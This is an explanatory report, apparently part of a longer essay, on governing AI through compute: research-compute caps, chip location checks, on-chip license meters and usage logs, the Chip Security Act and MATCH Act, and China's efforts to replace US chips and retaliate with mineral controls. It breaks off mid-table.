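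But developing those algorithms also takes computing, because researchers have to test their ideas by training many models, most of which they never release. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he reports that the finished models need less of it than outsiders believed. A government that wanted to slow the leaders might therefore do so more effectively by limiting research compute than by limiting the size of any one training run.

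Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, supports this with a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The labor can come from people or AI. By this formula, halving research compute slows progress by about 27%, and cutting it to a quarter slows it by about 46%. Tadepalli applies the formula to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. He argues that the company probably also expanded its research compute, which would reduce AI's share to less than half. The exponents are guesses. Outsiders also can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

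In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing, that auditors check the figures, and that the companies move computing from improving models to serving customers and to safety research. In their illustration, the share spent on making models more capable falls from 64% to 19%. By Greenblatt's formula, that would slow software progress by about 42% if research labor stayed the same. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year, which they consider too short to be a solution.

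A limit on the share of a company's computing that goes to research doesn't go out of date when methods improve, as a limit on the number of operations does, but its effect depends on how the rule defines research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that makes models stronger. Serving customers, for example, is hard to classify because a company can use their conversations to train its next model.

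## Can outsiders check where chips are and what they are used for?

Governments can enforce a limit on chips or training only if someone other than the developer can check compliance. Outsiders can find most of the very large data centers that nobody tries to hide. They can also confirm roughly where a chip is, as long as its owner keeps it online and nobody has copied the secret key inside it. Finding out what the chip computes is much harder, and for now outsiders mostly have to rely on the owner's records.

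### Finding data centers

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from permits for its backup generators and from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling fans indicate the maximum power the site can use. Dividing that maximum by the power each chip needs gives an approximate chip count.

Outsiders can track only part of the world's AI compute. When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, the sites in it held about 15% of the total and were mostly in the United States. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because a building with 2,000 accelerators looks like any other data center from above. Permits are also less useful in countries that don't publish them.

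Thermal imaging can reveal equipment that an owner has not declared. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that xAI was running only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at its data center there. The Southern Environmental Law Center had the site photographed from a plane with a thermal camera, and the images showed at least 33 turbines giving off heat. Ansari considers power monitoring already good enough to find large computing sites, but it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published a study of how often it would raise false alarms.

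Whether someone could hide a data center depends mainly on its size. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 H100s need about 280 megawatts, and few buildings use that much. Doing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take 32,000 H100s, which need only about 45 megawatts. A large aluminum smelter uses more than ten times as much, so a government could put the chips inside one without its power lines or heat looking unusual. Small training runs leave almost no trace. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model from an international group of researchers, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to Ansari, roughly as much as 120 American homes.

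Intelligence agencies have other methods, such as informants and intercepted messages. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, before it started operating. A secret data center would also involve many builders, suppliers and engineers who might talk. But we can't infer from cases like Qom how often hiding works, because nobody can count the sites that remain secret.

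Inspectors could also start from the chips instead of the buildings. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that follows each chip from the factory through every later owner. If a factory had made 100,000 chips and inspectors could find only 90,000, they would know to look for the rest. The registry would work best for new chips, because companies have already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents without one. Several hundred thousand of those have probably been smuggled into China.

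### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a random number and timing the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a message arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 500 kilometers from the sender. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every router on the way adds a delay.

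A cheating owner can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. The check cannot prove that a chip is far away, because a slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or just from a busy network.

A regulator could use a server in Singapore to check that chips are in Johor, about 25 kilometers away, by timing their replies. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A limit of 5 milliseconds would easily catch a chip that had moved to Shenzhen. Checking chips in Hanoi would be harder, because the city is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. A chip in Nanning, China, could reply to a server in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds, so the regulator would need a much stricter limit or more servers.

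Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A signal's round trip over that distance takes only a third of a millisecond, so small network delays can hide the difference between two neighboring data centers. This imprecision hardly matters for keeping chips out of China. The bigger limitation is that timing can't show who is using a chip, so it would not help BIS find a data center in Johor that was breaking the November rule by renting chips to a Chinese company.

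A smuggler could also keep a chip offline, since training doesn't need an internet connection. The server would get no reply, as if the chip had broken or its owner had thrown it away, and someone would have to visit the data center to find out what had happened. A government might be able to extract the secret key and have an ordinary computer near the server reply in the chip's place, but that would probably be too difficult for most smugglers.

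### Nvidia's tool

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. It estimates the chips' location from data about the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In a press release on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

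Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if they were all B300s, they would make up only about 2% of the computing power Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support, so it excludes the H100 and H200. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites itself.

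### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of check on advanced chips abroad. The options are inspections, statements by companies about where their chips are, and location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill could become law without location signals ever being required.

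The Chip Security Act has become weaker since lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that version with the one a House committee passed in March 2026. The original gave Commerce 180 days to require security mechanisms, and the newer version gives it a year. Stronger mechanisms may not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. They may never become compulsory, because the wording has changed from Commerce "shall" require them to Commerce "may" require them. Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticizes the bill for asking only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, so surprise visits would be much more useful.

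The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor who used to design chips as a particle physicist, says Nvidia representatives told him privately in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

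Foster's account comes from Newsroom America's summary of an interview with MIT Technology Review. The summary warrants some caution because it also says that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and he still held the job in December. But other reporting supports Foster. In 2025, independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to prevent theft.

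Nvidia's tool has since made it hard to argue that verifying a chip's location is infeasible. The objection that it is untested is still partly true, since nobody has published a test in which skilled people tried to fake a chip's location. Congress could pay a team to try before the rules take effect.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. China's government objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the three bills on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and negotiators expected to release the full text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As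 of December 4, Congress had not yet voted on the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, and the Chip Security Act seems likely to become law.

*Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) proposed licenses that expire, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU.

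### Measuring what chips compute

Ansari reviewed the research on 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rated how close each is to being usable. Where earlier studies disagreed, Ansari used the more pessimistic rating. Methods rated "near-term" need engineering work but no new science.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | The most computing a customer could have done | Usable now | They leave out companies that own their chips |
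| Power monitoring | That a site runs many machines | Usable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks the same |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if customers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against cheating |
| Identity checks | Who the customer is | Near-term | Customers can split work among several companies |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |
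| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as it claims | Among the least mature | Still years from use |

The methods at the top of the table suit a government supervising domestic companies, since it can demand records and punish lies. Rival countries would need the methods at the bottom, because neither would trust the other's records.

The H100 already has counters that track its operations, data traffic and power use. However, engineers included them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could alter the readings. Researchers have therefore proposed on-chip meters that would be harder to tamper with.

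One design puts about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about half a percent of an H100. Each block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops a necessary part of the chip until a new license arrives. To get a license, the block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it, and the block checks the signature against a key permanently built in at the factory. Each license fits only one random number, so the owner can't use it twice. Someone trying to cheat would have to disable thousands of blocks spread over the chip, although the blocks have no protective case around them.

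Another design puts a single guard processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats it. It might also slow the chip down, but nobody has published figures on how much.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work started now, that point would not come until between 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, developers will probably need far less computing power to match today's AI abilities.

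A meter would count operations without showing what they were for. Three months of training a frontier model could produce the same reading as three months of answering customers' questions. Inspectors would also need to know which chips had worked together.

### The risks of built-in controls

A chip that needs a license to run is riskier for its owner than one that can only report its location, because the license issuer can turn it off. If hackers stole the issuer's signing key, they could give smuggled chips unlimited licenses. If they took the licensing service offline for long enough, they could shut down data centers around the world, including ones that hospitals and banks rely on.

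Engineers also have to decide what a chip does when it can't reach the licensing authority. A reader of Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that in a data center that blocks outside connections, a remote control would either do nothing or disable the chip completely. If it did nothing, a smuggler could keep using the chip, but if it disabled the chip, an honest customer with a network failure would suffer. Letting chips run for several weeks without contact is a reasonable compromise, but it also gives a smuggler several weeks of use.

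In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator published no evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. American lawmakers had recently proposed chip-tracking requirements, which made the accusation easier to believe. Nvidia argued that a built-in off switch would eventually help hackers.

The company compared the idea with the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Officials would have held a copy of each chip's key so they could listen in with legal permission. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access, and few people bought one. Blaze's discovery is a good reason to let outside experts attack a design before any law requires it.

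The privacy risk of location checks is small by comparison, because most large commercial data centers have publicly known addresses and a position accurate to 20 miles reveals little more. An army that runs accelerators at a secret base would have more reason to object. Location checks therefore seem worthwhile now, while off switches carry much larger risks and would not help for several years. Off switches might still make sense in a treaty, if countries considered the danger from AI serious enough and shared control of the licenses.

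### Keeping logs of how companies use their chips

Larsen and Dean's proposed slowdown would rely on records instead of new hardware. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips did. Every entry would give the type of chip, the hours of use, the time, and who ran the job. Research entries would include the code and data. Entries for running a finished model would record which model, how much text it processed, and whether its output was used to train another model.

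The entries would also link to one another. If an AI agent started a training experiment, for example, the experiment's entry would link to the agent's. An auditor who found a suspicious job could then trace what started it and what it led to.

Because the database covers all of a company's chips, the used and idle hours the company reports have to add up to the total available. A company with 100,000 GPUs has 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If its jobs account for 30 million and it reports 2 million as idle, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 1.6 million.

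The company would then sort the jobs into categories, using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has not slowed down, 64% of the computing goes to research that improves models and 19% to serving customers, while 7% is idle. The rest goes to safeguards, other research, and customer work that feeds into training. Research that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.

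Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving its models, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing in that category were mislabeled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 1% were mislabeled, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognize that the project was mislabeled from its description, which a dishonest company would write to sound harmless.

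Larsen and Dean admit that this basic version would not stop companies with strong reasons to cheat. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are using computers outside the database, such as another company's, and labeling capabilities research as something else. They say employees could do either without openly lying. The database would also lack transcripts from some business customers, because the AI company has agreed not to keep their conversations. A company might disguise its own research as this private traffic.

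Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. No auditor has tested this estimate at a real company. If the 6% refers to all of the company's computing, the error would be too large to enforce a ban on big training runs. A company with a million H100s could hide the use of 60,000 of them, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

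A slowdown can tolerate more error. Suppose a company agrees to reduce capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 15%, but cheats and uses 21%. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would still slow by 39%, instead of 48%, if the amount of research labor stayed the same.

The logs would be extremely sensitive because they would show a company's research plans, its training data and many of its customers' conversations. Having all of this in one place would make it a target for theft. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and taking away only totals. Larsen and Dean would start by adding the reports to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for lying.

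### Checking a rival country

The United States and China would probably not let each other's auditors read such logs. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that reveals less. Chips would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the training run. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the run on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

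Inspectors would need to check only a small number of chips. If a secret training run used a tenth of a country's chips, a random sample of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the chips used in the run. But the sample has to come from a complete list of the country's chips. If the country kept 30,000 chips off the list, sampling would not detect training on them, so inspectors would first have to find and count the chips.

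Ansari argues that a treaty's controls can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence. A country that found such evidence could demand an explanation or leave the treaty. Making tampering detectable is more realistic than building a chip that even a government laboratory could never open, but the fingerprints and meters this approach would apply to are not ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, also concede that some of their mechanisms, especially those that change the hardware, are not ready.

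With today's methods, rival governments could verify a complete shutdown of large known data centers much more easily than a slowdown. A shut-down data center uses little power and gives off little heat, so an inspector can confirm the shutdown with an electricity meter, without seeing any code. If the data center keeps running to serve customers, an inspector can't tell from the meter whether some of its chips are training a new model.

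## Can countries that are shut out replace the hardware or retaliate?

A country that can't buy advanced chips can try to make its own, or it can withhold something its opponent needs. China is doing both. Its chip industry is growing quickly from a small base, and in 2025 its control of rare earth metals helped push the United States to back down in a trade war.

### Why targets look for a way out

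*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that much of the world's business runs through a few hubs. Supporters of globalization had expected trade to spread economic power too widely for anyone to use it against others. A government with legal power over a hub can spy on what passes through it. It can also deny an adversary access, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". Their two cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

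Farrell and Newman also considered the danger of overusing this power, since each use gives other countries a reason to find an alternative. Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians proposed removing it from SWIFT. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the idea as a bargaining advantage within a "contained system". The system has to be contained because a customer with another supplier can ignore the threat.

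Some researchers think countries targeted by export restrictions usually find alternatives quickly. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes studied what happened after China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Prices rose steeply, but smugglers got around the restrictions, manufacturers used less, and mines in Australia and California increased production. Within about two years, prices had fallen sharply.

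But the alternatives to Chinese rare earths were weaker than they looked. The owner of the Californian mine went bankrupt in 2015, after cheap Chinese supplies had returned, and China still refined about 90% of the world's rare earths when it restricted them again in 2025. Customers will pay for a second supplier while they fear losing the first, but often stop when they no longer do. China's effort to replace American chips therefore depends partly on how long it expects the controls to last.

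### Huawei's accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are much more powerful. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's total comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

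Huawei does better on memory speed, which helps most with inference. One version of the 950 roughly matches the H100's memory speed. If that version sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It ships a system with 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard system, and plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a system that large, data moving between distant chips shares links with other traffic, so the system's speed depends on software that keeps related work on nearby chips.

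Many Ascend chips are only partly Chinese. In Epoch AI's model, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 use slower memory, probably from China, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. In 2025, Huawei also relied heavily on logic chips that TSMC had made for another company without knowing they were for Huawei. The growth in Ascend production therefore overstates how far China has replaced foreign suppliers.

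Other Chinese designers face the same shortage. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but Tom's Hardware warned that it might not find enough HBM for them.

### SMIC's factories

SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Because SMIC has no EUV machines, Epoch AI doesn't expect it to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before 2030.

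SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does with similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC needs about three for comparable chips.

Defects are a particular problem for AI accelerators because a large chip is more likely to contain one. If 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, then with the same density of defects, only about 18% of the 665-square-millimeter chips in Huawei's 2025 accelerator would work. The figure would be about 35% for the 400-square-millimeter chips in the Ascend 950, which is probably why Huawei made them smaller.

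Despite these problems, SMIC may no longer be Huawei's main constraint. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for Huawei's needs. Epoch AI now considers memory the bottleneck.

### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the early warning gave Huawei more than a year of extra production.

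China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is starting to replace the foreign supply. The 240,000 Ascends that Epoch AI thinks will use Chinese HBM need about a million stacks, a small fraction of the old stockpile. Even that estimate could be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of November, and that Huawei doesn't name the source of the memory it ships.

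With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory production expands enormously and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but four to six times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies can use now, including rented and smuggled chips. China could remain far behind Nvidia and still have plenty of chips for training dangerous models.

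### Lithography machines

SMIC depends on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older than EUV and nearly all come from ASML. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind, and would deliver the first ones to SMIC, CXMT and another Chinese chipmaker that year. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. A month before the report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

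The forecast could still prove right, since a first delivery is far from commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at about five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. SMIC also has to find out whether the machines can run day and night without ruining wafers.

EUV is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML systems. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to TrendForce (2025). The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people familiar with the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

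In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, and a machine with a weaker light source prints fewer wafers an hour. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade the US that controls are pointless.

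ASML took about 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to large-scale use. China can learn from ASML's machines and has hired some of its former engineers, but even if it moved twice as fast, it would not reach large-scale use until the early 2030s.

| Step | What China has working | Volume in 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Ascend 950 | 1.5 million Huawei chips of all types | Under 4% of Nvidia's compute |
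| Fabrication | 7-nanometer-class process | Tens of thousands of wafers a month | Half of TSMC's transistor density |
| HBM | Early production at CXMT | Enough for perhaps 240,000 Ascends | Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM |
| Immersion DUV machines | First commercial machines | About 5 a year | ASML makes about 130 |
| EUV machines | Prototype that produces light | None | ASML has sold them for years |

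Huawei hopes to reduce its need for better lithography by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that the first phone chip made this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimeter. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are larger and run much hotter, which makes stacking harder, and the first stacked one is not due until 2030. American controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

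### Which models use Chinese chips

Chinese developers still find it hard to train large models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software years behind.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 it described training a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and reported results comparable to DeepSeek's R1. This shows that the chips can be used to train a large model, but no customer knows them as well as Huawei does.

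Running finished models on Chinese chips is easier than training new ones on them. DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V3.2 model in September 2025, and Huawei and Cambricon chips could run it from the first day. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Even if Chinese chips never become good enough for training, Chinese companies could use them to serve customers and save their Nvidia chips for training.

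### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by arguing that they would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, and in November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers had to use Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company's market share in China had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware. He presumably meant legal sales, since Chinese developers kept using rented and smuggled Nvidia chips.

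This is a serious problem for the argument that sales keep China dependent. Cheap Chinese rare earths ruined the Californian mine because nobody stopped American customers from buying them. Beijing can protect Huawei from the same fate by limiting imports. It can let in Nvidia chips when Chinese ones are scarce and keep them out when Huawei has enough to sell, so China would get the extra computing without becoming dependent.

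The argument still has some force. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia when they can get it, and Huawei improves its software partly by learning from customers who push its chips to their limits. Every developer who stays with Nvidia deprives Huawei of that help. But American officials can't keep developers on Nvidia by approving sales unless Beijing approves the purchases too.

### Rare earths and Nexperia

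China's own chokepoints are mostly in minerals. In December 2024, a day after the US tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some car factories outside China had to stop production for lack of magnets. The US responded in May by restricting chip design software, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to approve more rare earth exports.

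In October 2025 China copied the American practice of applying export controls to goods made abroad. Its new rules would have required a Chinese license for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, far below the usual American threshold of 25%. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but on October 30 he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules and the ban on the three minerals, and the US suspended its new controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The older American controls on AI chips and China's April license requirements remained in place.

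The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia became part of the same conflict. It makes simple chips, many costing only a few cents, which cars use by the hundred. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on a US blacklist. On September 30, 2025, the day after the US extended its controls to subsidiaries, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared Wingtech would move technology and production to China. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Honda had to cut production in North America. China began allowing exports again after the truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

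Other companies could make Nexperia's chips, but carmakers need months to test and approve a new supplier. A country can therefore do considerable damage by blocking a step in the supply chain that others could easily replace but haven't yet.

American officials are also trying to end their country's dependence on Chinese supplies. In July 2025 the Defense Department invested in MP Materials, which now runs the Californian mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years so that cheap Chinese supplies could not ruin the mine again.

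### The response to the November 2026 rule

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, 2026, the day after the US announced its limits on remote access, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The limits could hurt China a lot, because IFP had forecast that Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced compute from data centers abroad by the end of 2027.

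But a week later, China extended its suspension of the mineral ban. It could have retaliated just by letting the suspension expire on November 27. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several reasons for Beijing's patience: Xi and Trump were due to meet again in December, Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and it was not yet clear how strictly the US would enforce the rule.

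The suspension and China's pause on the additional rare earth controls now both end on January 10, 2027. The American deadline for licensing existing rentals is February 17. Beijing can therefore decide on its mineral controls before it knows the rule's full effect, or extend the suspension again and wait.

### Do controls buy time or build a rival?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. On this view, delaying Chinese chipmaking by even a few years could decide which country leads at the most important moment. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Both men had a commercial interest in their positions, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers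 and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

If Amodei is right, Chinese developers will stay short of compute until around 2030 and keep looking for foreign chips. If Huang is right, they will switch to Huawei for good, and their money and feedback will help Huawei improve until it can compete with Nvidia in other countries. The US would then lose both the revenue and the power to cut China off.

So far, the evidence favors Amodei's side on how long the controls will hold China back. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028, even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers. But the early DUV machines suggest that such forecasts can underestimate China. Huawei has also gained customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia.

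Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. Controls can keep China short of chips until 2030 and leave it with a stronger industry afterward. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much happens in AI before 2030. China would probably have built much of that industry anyway, since it set up its first large national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the US restricted AI chips.

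The effect also depends on what the US restricts. A ban on Nvidia's accelerators gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for SMIC and CXMT to supply Huawei. If the US restricts the accelerators but lets China buy the machines, it increases demand for Huawei's chips without doing much to limit their production.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in Congress, would tighten restrictions on the machines. It covers immersion DUV systems, including support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt similar controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands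 strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

The ban on support could do more immediate damage than a ban on new sales. Without repairs and spare parts, Chinese factories would gradually lose production from machines they already own. About five Chinese-made machines a year could not make up for that loss. The ban would also give SMIC and CXMT the strongest reason yet to help Chinese toolmakers improve.

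ASML would lose much of its business in China, which provided about a third of its system sales in 2025. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that other countries would not dictate Dutch policy. On November 30, 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls already worked and that there was "no leakage". The Reuters report that China built its EUV prototype partly from ASML components casts doubt on his claim, although the parts may have come from secondhand machines outside Europe.

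Supporters have linked the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, and the Dutch government is trying to get the act removed. If it becomes law in December with the 150-day deadline intact, the allies will have until about May 2027 to act.

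## Who holds this power, and what limits its use?

Only a few states can deny anyone the hardware for AI, while nearly every state has some power over the online services its people use. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court could make X comply in 2024 because the company wanted Brazilian users, but Brazil has no comparable hold over the makers of AI chips. Since November 2026, a Brazilian-owned company has needed a US government license to import advanced accelerators, and no Brazilian judge can overrule a refusal.

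### The governments that can refuse

| Government | Hardware it can withhold | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerators, design software, chipmaking machines, and most foreign-made AI chips | Controls on China since 2022 |
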